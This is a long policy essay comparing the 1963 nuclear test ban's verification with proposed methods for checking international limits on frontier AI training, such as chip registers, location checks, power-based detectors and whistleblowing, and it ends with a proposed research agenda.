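Richards and Zavales think that the low opinion of seismology in 1963 did much to prevent a complete ban. They calculate that the network planned in Geneva would have been about ten times more sensitive than the United States then required. They suggest that better research a few years earlier might have changed the outcome.

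Van der Vink and Paine mostly blame politics. They argue that several American administrations did not want to stop developing new weapons, and that opponents of a ban exaggerated the uncertainty in seismic measurements to avoid saying so. Paine was not neutral, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group involved in the campaign for seismic monitoring. But a complete ban came more than 25 years after seismologists could have monitored one, which supports their argument for the later period.

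It fits the years before 1963 less well. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Khrushchev all seem to have wanted a comprehensive ban, and the uncertainty was real. Barth's account suggests that more data would have helped then, but only if the data left little room for interpretation. Research could also make agreement harder. The muffling theory began with a suggestion from Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, and the Soviets were outraged that the Americans had studied how to cheat.

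The 1963 treaty is the strongest evidence that verification matters, because it covered mainly the kinds of test that each side was confident it could detect alone. Research made it possible to cover underground tests too, but governments took decades to act on it. The treaty also helped improve monitoring. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that monitoring improved, and much of the improvement came from studying the underground tests that the treaty allowed.

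### How AI differs

An underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so the United States could monitor Soviet tests without Soviet help. AI training produces no signal that reveals from a distance what a model can do. Data centres are visible and use a lot of power, but outsiders can't tell from that whether a company is training a dangerous model or running a popular one. Monitoring AI will therefore probably depend more on access inside the other side's territory, which the negotiators of 1963 failed to agree on.

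Only three governments negotiated the 1963 treaty. The 1996 treaty gave each of 44 countries a veto over its entry into force, and thirty years later it is still not in force. An AI agreement that starts with the few countries that have frontier developers would have a better chance of taking effect, though it would need a way to add others as they catch up.

Those three governments also owned the bombs and the test sites. When they agreed to suspend testing in 1958, their own laboratories had to obey. But private companies build most frontier AI, so a government would need the power to impose a slowdown before it could promise one. The companies also hold much of the data researchers would need, and they have commercial reasons to withhold it, as Anthropic did with METR's most informative evidence.

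AI may differ most from nuclear testing in how fast it changes. A kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974, so seismologists could spend a decade learning to measure it. A test of an AI model can be out of date within a year, and a programme as slow as VELA would deliver its methods long after the models it had studied were obsolete. But AI researchers with access to a model can repeat an experiment thousands of times in a week, which is an advantage over the Geneva experts, who had a single explosion to study.

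## Checking compliance with limits on AI development

Most proposals for checking limits on AI development rely on access to the other side's chips, data centres or staff. Researchers have been working out the details since 2023 and tested some of the instruments on real chips in 2026. How much these checks can establish depends on what the rule limits.

### Three rules and what inspectors would need to know

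A cap on training computation limits the number of arithmetic operations that can be used to train one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set an outright ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the focus is on computation because advanced models need a great deal of it and large collections of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

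Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work of checking a rule into four tasks:

1. Confirm that the developer produced each declared model in the way it claims.
2. Confirm that the model has the required properties, such as a passing test score.
3. Confirm that known data centres did no undeclared work.
4. Confirm that nobody is using hidden data centres.

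Checking compliance with a cap on computation requires everything on the list except test scores. If a developer can train a second, undeclared model, an accurate report about the first does little to show that the developer is within the cap.

If a rule requires developers to test a model before release, the test scores matter, and inspectors would need to know that the developer released the same model it tested, without retraining it in between. Hidden data centres are less of a problem if the rule covers only products on sale, because a developer can't sell a model to the public in secret. They are a bigger problem if the rule covers internal use, which it would have to do to prevent break-ins like the one at Medicare.

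A limit on the speed of automated AI research is hard even to define. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that governments could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period. This would require measuring the increase, which METR could not do precisely even from inside Anthropic.

A rule could instead limit what goes into the research, such as the number of chips AI agents can use for it. Such a limit is easier to define, but compliance is still hard to observe. An AI agent designing an experiment and a chatbot answering a customer are both doing inference, the ordinary use of a trained model, so the chips do much the same work. To tell the two uses apart, an inspector would probably have to look at what the model was reading and writing.

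The experiments can also be very small. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For around half of these innovations, developers needed less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations in total. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) Eight H100s running at a realistic speed can do that many operations in under four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

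However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers still have to test the promising ideas on big clusters. Scher suggests checking the code of training runs on those clusters for new methods. A speed limit may therefore be easier to enforce when developers use research results in a large training run than during the research itself.

### Registers and location checks

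*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) laid out a plan that much of the later work builds on. Governments would keep a directory of who owns each advanced AI chip. The chips would occasionally record traces of their activity, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the traces with the owner's records of its training runs.

A directory of new chips is practical because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

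Chips that are already in use are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only about 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for many forbidden training runs.

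Owners can also move or resell chips after registering them. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a request and times the response. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if it gets to the chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the response, but can't make it seem closer by speeding up the signal.

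*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version of location verification already works on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported AI chips. Because a different chip might answer in place of the registered one, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip by its tiny manufacturing differences. Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is being used for.

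### How visible a forbidden run would be

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The smallest forbidden run would take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days would therefore take about 29,000 chips.

At a megawatt per thousand chips, the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use, this site would draw about 29 megawatts. Satellites can usually spot a data centre that large from its cooling equipment, but the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

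| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The evidence for a detection limit of around 10 megawatts comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller ones. But a developer willing to spend two years on the same run would need fewer chips, about 4,000, and their power use of about 4 megawatts would be below the detection limit.

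Random inspections are harder to evade by spreading a training run over a longer time, because the chips involved go through more rounds of inspection. Suppose a country's register is complete and 1 percent of the chips on it are being misused. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include none of the misused ones is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so inspecting 300 chips has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

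The chance of detection depends on the share of registered chips that the run uses. A run on 29,000 chips would use 1 percent of a register of 2.9 million. If the register covered all 20.2 million frontier chips, the same run would use 0.14 percent, and inspectors who checked 300 chips would have a 35 percent chance of catching it. They would need to check about 2,100 chips to restore the chance to 95 percent.

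The chance of detection depends even more on the register being complete. If the cheater kept half of the misused chips off the register, that chance would fall from 95 percent to 78 percent. If the cheater kept all of them off, inspectors could examine every registered chip without finding any misuse.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. The calculation assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10^24 operations would raise the number to more than 2,000.

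### Records that inspectors can partly re-run

An inspection is useful only if a misused chip holds evidence of the misuse. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software occasionally takes a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short code that changes completely if the data changes, and nobody can practically recover the data from it. Inspectors can later use the hash to confirm that the developer is showing them the original data.

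The developer also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that the result is close to what the developer recorded. The result won't match exactly, because small hardware errors accumulate.

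Re-running a random sample of stretches takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. If a transcript has 1,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 100 of them, re-running 30 has about a 96 percent chance of finding a false one and uses 3 percent of the original computation. If the developer needed to falsify only one stretch, the chance would be 3 percent.

A developer might also forge a whole transcript that leads to the right final model. Researchers have found forgeries that beat early versions of this method. Shavit left a secure version as an open problem, and Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such forgeries as one in 2025.

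Many chips already in use can't keep trustworthy logs, so other researchers want to collect evidence from the data centre's cables instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would hash all data entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and could later ask the developer to produce the matching data for a secure check. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

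Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot system it is building that uses network taps and re-computation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. One rack is far smaller than a data centre with 29,000 chips, and training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data.

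A similar arrangement could check a required test before release. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The developer would bring the model, the other side would bring secret test questions, and only the result would leave the centre. Hashes would show whether the developer later used the same model that was tested. The two sides would still have to agree on which score was dangerous.

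### Hardware that reports or limits its own use

Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on secret data and see only the results. Harack and colleagues think this could be useful soon, though it needs more testing against sophisticated attacks. Entirely new hardware features would take several years to reach enough chips. It would also be hard to convince China that an American chip had no hidden functions, because nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

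Devices outside the chip avoid much of this problem, and Harack and colleagues think engineers could build and deploy some of them within several months. The most thorough experiments so far have measured power draw. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97 percent accuracy in telling training from inference and from non-AI work, based on the power draw of a single H200. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98 percent accuracy on nine types of chip, but with readings from the chips themselves.

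Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect this to work. For the same amount of text, training uses about three times as much energy as inference, and a cheat can spread out the extra energy use but can't avoid it. In their study, though, detection fell to 43 percent for one kind of disguise the detector had not been trained on. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, it fell as low as 48 percent, but adding a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

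Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on the supply current of an H200 GPU doing its declared work. The detector flagged anything that looked different, so nobody had to anticipate how training might be disguised. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

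Even that false alarm rate would be far too high for a large site. If it applied to each of 29,000 chips, inspectors would get about 79,000 false alarms a day. The rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. A real system could combine readings from many chips, but Kimpson tested only one chip running a small model. The detector can also fail without warning if training was under way when inspectors recorded the "normal" work, so they would have to supervise that recording closely.

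Measuring a whole building's power use would take fewer sensors but reveal less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried three detection rules on simulated loads. Five loads that involved no training all looked like training, because a building's meter shows only how the total power rises and falls.

Other hardware would limit what chips can do. Large-scale training requires chips to exchange data much faster than most inference does, so slow connections between groups of chips could hinder training while still allowing most inference. The experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support this, and Amodo has built a prototype. Under a more ambitious idea, a large training run could start only after several governments had approved it cryptographically. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no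 prototype of that exists, and nobody has settled what would happen if one government stopped responding.

Almost none of this equipment has been tested against people determined to defeat it. The start-up Lucid Computing has set up racks of H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. Those results will be better evidence than the accuracy figures above, because the cheats in the electricity experiments did not adapt to Kimpson's detector.

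### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could start using them first.

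Scher, who catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Governments could offer informants rewards, as well as asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries request inspections of any site at short notice, though none has ever done so.

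Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. Suppose 500 people know about a forbidden project, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 92 percent. With 50 people, it is only 22 percent. People selected by a government for a secret project may also be more loyal than average.

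Automating AI research would make compliance with limits on it harder to check, just as those limits became more important. A project now needs both chips and experts, but once AI systems can do the research, it may need only chips and a few people to maintain them.

### Hidden chips, better algorithms and scattered training

The most serious objection to all these methods is that a country could hide some of its chips and let the rest be monitored honestly. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They reply that if countries track new chips from the factory, hidden stocks can't grow, so investigators mainly have to find the chips that were already missing when the agreement began. Those chips would also fall further behind newer ones each year. This answers the objection well for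 a cap on the largest training runs, but poorly for limits on research that needs only eight chips.

Better algorithms make a fixed cap on computation less effective, even if nobody hides anything. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that took 29,000 chips for 100 days would take about 3,200 chips for the same time after two years and 1,100 after three. An agreement can lower the cap over time, but a lower cap affects many more harmless projects and requires many more inspectors. An agreement can also restrict research that improves the algorithms, but compliance with that rule is the hardest to check.

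More computing power has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause. As their computing power grows during the pause, a secret breakout takes less time, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring and adding matched safety research that both sides can verify extends this to 31.8 months. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but the model suggests that better monitoring could make an agreement last substantially longer, though not permanently.

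A developer could also split a training run across many small sites. Each site would be harder to detect, but more people would be in a position to reveal the run. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations in very small installations would need about 130 host sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that hiding a large training run underwater would be much harder than the alternatives, mainly because such runs need so much hands-on maintenance.

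The 2025 surveys disagree about how much of this a verification system has to handle. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that scattered training works well and that algorithms improve quickly. They still conclude that countries, which can't verify rules for computation in data centres today, could do so after about five years of serious effort. Under those assumptions, inspectors would also have to monitor small data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten found would be hard to locate. The five-year estimate therefore seems more convincing for known data centres than for a whole country.

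### Trade secrets and spying

Companies would worry that inspectors could steal their models, code or customer data, and governments would worry about military secrets, as the Soviet Union did in 1958. Hashes and neutral data centres are meant to address these concerns. The design by Cankaya and colleagues splits the cable that carries hashes to the verifier, so that the developer receives an identical copy of everything sent and can see that nothing else is leaving.

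The place where inspectors re-run the work is harder to protect because it must handle the secret data and run complicated software. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes putting at least three separate computers there, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. A result would leave the room only after the outputs of all three were compared. The design is a draft, and its author, Cankaya, invites other specialists to find its faults. Cankaya aims for a total cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

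Cankaya also points out that a failed check could mean either that someone cheated or that a component broke. The agreement would soon collapse if every fault counted as a violation, but one side could cheat and blame a fault if the other always accepted that excuse. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to move from a failed check to closer inspection. The IAEA similarly investigates anomalies before it accuses anyone.

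Verification could also give governments too much power over their own citizens. Scher's list includes sting operations, lie detectors and software that monitors researchers' computers, and Scher warns that governments could use such measures for political repression. Baker and colleagues would limit the danger by leaving small-scale computing alone and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. But much AI research begins with small-scale computing, so the first safeguard would leave that research unchecked.

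Military data centres are likely to be the hardest to inspect. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can check the chips without seeing that equipment. An agreement could exempt military sites, which would remove much of the fear of spying, but each side would then know least about the other's military chips, which would be its main concern.

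## What the cases share and the research they call for

The table compares the main attempts at coordination on AI. It also includes the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963, which did limit something that mattered to its signatories.

| Case | Who it binds | What it restricts | What others can observe | Cost of a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Models that exceed a company's own risk thresholds | Published safety frameworks | Bad publicity | 12 companies had published by March 2025; some later weakened pause pledges |
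| White House accord, 2026 | 6 American companies | No model; it asks for controls and audits | Whether a company has an auditor and a board committee | Bad publicity | The companies agreed on dates, starting on 31 December |
| Pacing proposals, September 2026 | Nobody yet | Speed of development, with no figure | Public statements | None, though agreeing may break competition law | Companies admitted evaluators; subscribers sued; no joint limit |
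| Reporting rules in California and the EU | Frontier developers | Silence about serious incidents | Regulators see reports; rivals see little | Possible fines | OpenAI's Medicare breach probably fell outside both |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Each company, on its own terms | Nothing | Reports, after redactions | Evaluators can say that something is missing | METR measured Anthropic's acceleration, but only roughly |
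| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Two governments | Nothing; it promises warnings | Whether a warning arrives | None | No public definition of an incident |
| Joint tests by AI safety institutes | 10 members | Nothing | Published methods and scores | None | Three exercises and one set of guidance |
| Paris Call, 2026 | At first 6 countries and 10 companies | Nothing measurable | A planned public repository | Bad publicity | The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign |
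| Test ban treaty, 1963 | At first 3 governments | All nuclear tests except underground ones | Tests, using each side's own instruments | The others may resume testing | Fallout dropped sharply; underground testing continued |

Only the 1963 treaty set a clear limit that rivals could check for themselves. The reporting rules carry penalties but don't limit what a developer builds. The evaluators can see a great deal, but neither company has agreed to a speed limit for them to check. The Seoul commitments rule out some models, but each company decides which ones.

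### Recurring shortfalls

It is unclear what would count as breaking many of the promises. The US–China channel covers undefined "incidents", and the chief executives endorsed pacing without naming a speed. Askell and colleagues quote an older example, OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. It would be hard to tell which rival qualified or how close it had to be. When terms are this vague, even a company willing to punish cheating doesn't know when it should.

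Information also arrives late, usually from the party with the most to hide. News of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Rival developers are worse off than governments, because neither reporting law provides for telling them which developer had an accident.

There is little penalty for breaking most of these promises, and some of the most important actors never made them. No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had still not published frameworks in late 2025.

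American companies also don't know whether a joint limit on development speed would break competition law. Companies that admit evaluators don't know whether a court would force them to hand over what the evaluators write.

These problems compound. Suppose the parties have a 70 percent chance of agreeing that an act was a breach, a 60 percent chance of detecting it in time, and a 50 percent chance of then acting on it. Only 21 percent of breaches would be penalized, so the penalty would have to be almost five times the gain from cheating to deter anyone. Perfect detection alone would raise the figure to just 35 percent. Better monitoring therefore achieves little if nobody has defined a breach or decided how to respond to one.

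### What worked

Most of the successes involved tasks that outsiders could see had been completed. Eight companies published safety frameworks in the six months around the Seoul deadline. Three institutes worked out why their maths scores differed and nearly eliminated the gap. Inside access also helped, because it let METR compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report and tell the public that they differed.

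However, these tasks were also fairly undemanding. Publishing a document is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a model, so the cases can't show that a visible obligation would also work when it demanded more. The 1963 treaty is better evidence, because the three governments gave up a kind of testing they had been using.

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) listed six conditions that he expected to make international cooperation on AI more likely. We can use them to compare that treaty with a limit on AI. The assessments in the table are rough and based on the two cases.

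| Condition | Test ban treaty, 1963 | Joint limit on AI speed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Yes, after the Cuban missile crisis | Partly |
| They otherwise trust each other | No | No, at least between the United States and China |
| They agree on what compliance means | Yes | No |
| Others can verify it easily, publicly and quickly | Yes | No |
| Being cheated does limited harm | Mostly, since both could keep testing underground | Disputed, since a lead of a few months might be decisive |
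| There is little to gain by cheating | Mostly, for the same reason | No |

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty without trusting each other, which suggests that trust may matter less than the four conditions below it. One treaty isn't enough to prove this, but the possibility is encouraging because researchers can do more about definitions and verification than about trust.

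In 2018, Dafoe already thought that AI compared badly with other fields on the last four conditions. He hoped two things would make up for it. The parties might come to see racing as an existential risk, and relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. The first hope now looks more realistic, given the warnings from company leaders and *Qiushi*, but years of disputes over chips have damaged relations between China and the West.

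### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Researchers could test whether officials from two countries would agree on which events a clause covers. They would give American and Chinese participants the same twenty case files, including the Medicare breach, the Hugging Face attack and the chatbot's false report about a Chinese cargo ship. Half the participants would apply a general clause about "AI incidents", and the other half a list of specific triggers. The researchers would publish their predictions and methods beforehand so that they couldn't pick a convenient result later.

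As a rough benchmark, the two researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments agreed 76 percent of the time, and they worked on the same team. If two governments agreed as often, and each judgement were independent, they would agree on all of five events only about 25 percent of the time.

If the list of triggers raised agreement substantially, negotiators should adopt one. If agreement stayed low even with a list, better drafting wouldn't be enough, and the two governments would need someone to settle individual cases. Dafoe describes four kinds of outside body, from mildest to strongest: one that sets safety standards, one that rules on violations, one that can enforce its rulings, and one that controls the dangerous technology itself. He thought the first was almost certainly worth pursuing, because it would create common knowledge about what counts as compliance.

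### Measuring delays and testing the checks

Research should first measure the disclosure lag. Evaluators inside companies could record when each model first reached a given level on a fixed test, when the company told a government, and when it released the model. For accidents, they could record when each one happened, when the company noticed, and when it told those affected. Those dates would show whether a company needs better monitoring or a reporting deadline.

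These figures would show whether a threat to respond in kind can work. In the earlier example, a company had under eight months to notice and answer a breach. If it took three months to notice and two to respond, it would be fast enough. If it took seven months to notice, the threat would fail, and the companies would need evaluators who could report a breach before release.

Companies may fear that such data would show rivals how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that revealing this could be dangerous as well as commercially awkward. To avoid this, evaluators could publish only industry-wide figures. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals increase openness gradually, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one step. Companies could start with the dates for models they have already retired.

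It is also unclear whether a determined cheat could defeat the equipment for checking compliance. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers working on this technology as a small group. Kimpson detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, but that result is statistically consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.6 percent for similar disguises, and it sets no such limit for a disguise designed specifically to beat the detector.

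A proper trial would take place at a site with many chips instead of one. An outside team would get the detector's full design, several months, and a reward for every training run it hid from the inspectors, who wouldn't know when a run was coming. The trial would measure the share of runs the inspectors caught and the number of false alarms.

Before the trial, governments should say what detection rate they need. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, raising the detection rate from 50 to 90 percent would cut the necessary penalty from two points to about 1.1. If no realistic penalty is large enough at the rate measured in the trial, an agreement shouldn't rely on that device. The inspectors should see successful disguises before the public does, because publishing them immediately would also teach cheats how to evade detection.

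### Finding out what penalties add

Research could examine whether laws lead companies to disclose information they would not have disclosed otherwise. The scores for the 2023 White House commitments used evidence up to the end of 2024, a year before California's reporting law took effect. Repeating the scoring now would allow a comparison of disclosure before and after the law.

The obvious method is to compare companies that the law covers with companies that it doesn't. Suppose the average score rises from 50 to 65 among covered companies and from 50 to 58 among the others. The law's apparent effect is 7 points (15 − 8). But with six companies in each group, and changes that typically vary by 15 points between companies, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 19 points.

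Comparing what the law requires of each company with what it leaves optional would probably be more informative. The law requires large developers to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to pay outsiders who find flaws or to share safety information with rivals. If the required practices improved much more than the optional ones, legislators would have good reason to turn other promises into law. If both improved equally, public pressure may explain most of the improvement, and a voluntary promise with a deadline might be enough.

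Other industries provide longer records. Askell and colleagues contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which illustrates the difficulties of self-regulation, with the more successful Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The study they cite on Responsible Care describes it as self-regulation without sanctions, which may partly explain why it was less successful. Historians could examine how quickly each body discovered that members had broken its rules, and what it did to them.

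Exercises could test penalties before anyone writes them into a treaty. Intelligence Rising lacked a comparison group, which researchers could add by starting every game with an agreement in place and randomly choosing which games include inspections and a fixed penalty. If cheating occurred in 80 percent of games without these measures and 40 percent of games with them, twenty games of each kind would detect the difference about four times in five. Running 40 games is feasible, since the facilitators of Intelligence Rising had reviewed 43 by 2024. Serving officials would be the best players, though they would know that nobody's career depended on the result.

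### Asking why some actors stay out

A government may stay out of an agreement because it thinks the danger is small or because it expects others to cheat. Inspections address only the second reason. Researchers could ask officials and senior company staff on each side how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they would hold back if their rivals did, and how many rivals they expect to hold back.

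Suppose 70 percent of one side's officials would hold back, but the other side guesses 30 percent. In the stag hunt described earlier, each side needs to be more than 50 percent confident that the other will hold back, so the mistaken guess would be enough to cause a race. Publishing the true figure could help more than new inspection equipment. If the true figure were 30 percent, publishing it would make things worse, so the researchers and both governments should agree in advance on what to publish.

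The statement *Pacing the Frontier* already revealed something of this kind, but only about people who chose to sign it. Its signatories worked for competing companies, and researchers could ask each of them in a survey what they had expected colleagues at the other companies to do.

People may also lie, especially if they think a survey will affect negotiations. A list experiment can partly address this. Half the respondents see four statements and say only how many they agree with. The others see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "my government would secretly break a pause". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has individually admitted it. The method needs hundreds of respondents, so it would suit company staff better than a small group of senior officials.

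Access to China would be the hardest part, but it may be possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and a Chinese government-linked research academy alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A meeting of these contributors could also include an anonymous survey.

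### Finding out what the law allows

Legal scholars have ranked different kinds of cooperation by risk, but no company can rely on a ranking. In a more useful study, researchers would write several versions of the auditor scheme, each differing in one detail, such as whether the auditor tells rivals that a company failed a test. Thirty competition lawyers, chosen at random from a suitable list, would assess the versions independently. If most objected to the same detail, the designers could change it.

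Companies could then submit the best version to the Justice Department for a business review letter. If the department said it didn't intend to challenge the scheme, the companies could start with much less risk, although customers could still sue. If it refused, advocates of pacing would know to concentrate on legislation instead of waiting for an agreement between companies. Applying would also be a fairly good test of the companies' sincerity, since they would have to describe their plan in full.

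The same scholars should examine whether courts can demand evaluators' notes, and whether a law could protect the notes without hiding evidence from people an AI system has harmed. This question may affect more companies than the one about speed, because evaluators are already at work.

### What existing agendas leave out

Dafoe raised many of these questions years ago, as did Askell and colleagues. Dafoe asked whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, how openness affects them, and how sure a leader can be about its rivals' progress. Formal models have since produced partial and sometimes conflicting answers. But Dafoe deliberately gave little advice on priorities, and he wrote before there were safety frameworks or reporting laws to study.

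Askell and colleagues ended with four questions: how races between companies differ from races that governments lead or support, what role laws and standards should play, what can be learned from other industries, and how particular technical advances would change the competition. They did not specify what data would answer these questions.

Others tried to organise work on the problem even earlier. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership announced that the research company GoodAI planned to launch a public challenge in January 2018 on how to avoid an AI race. Duettmann and colleagues describe a workshop later that year where participants recommended that rivals begin by cooperating on issues with lower stakes. Participants also wanted research on how to "incentivize the incentivizer", meaning how to get governments to reward caution. Neither effort produced a sustained research programme on the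 scale of VELA Uniform.

Technical agendas are much more detailed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) sorts problems by what governments need to do (such as assess, verify or secure) and by the target (data, computing power, models or deployed systems). The paper covers checking where chips are and what they are computing, but does not address why a rival would accept these checks. Reuel and colleagues say that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance.

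*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its 2026 successor had participants from 13. The successor calls for shared incident reporting, ways to measure how far AI is automating AI research, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping commitments. These would all help, but the successor excludes policy research and emphasizes "areas of mutual interest", where rivals can work together without giving up much competitive advantage. Limiting the speed of AI development would require them to give up a lot, so the agenda leaves out the hardest part of the coordination problem.

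Better safety techniques won't necessarily fill that gap. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is proportional to capability's lead over safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability can.

The research agenda closest to the problem is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene. It lists about 400 research questions under four scenarios: an international halt, an American national project, light regulation, and mutual threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher mainly want to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand.

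Barnett and Scher's list covers both technical and institutional questions, including how to create a shared understanding of the risks. Its main weakness is that it is too long to serve as a plan, and they acknowledge that many of the questions are still one or two steps from being well-defined projects. It also gives much less attention to a moderate slowdown among companies than to a complete halt. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely might order the questions very differently, though Barnett and Scher reasonably argue that the ability to stop would also be useful against terrorism and other dangers.

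Funding follows a similar pattern. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets priorities for technical research. The philanthropy's *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered two tiers of grants, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, sought ways to verify how AI chips are used, partly with a US–China treaty in mind. Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker, has a broader call that includes government and company policy.

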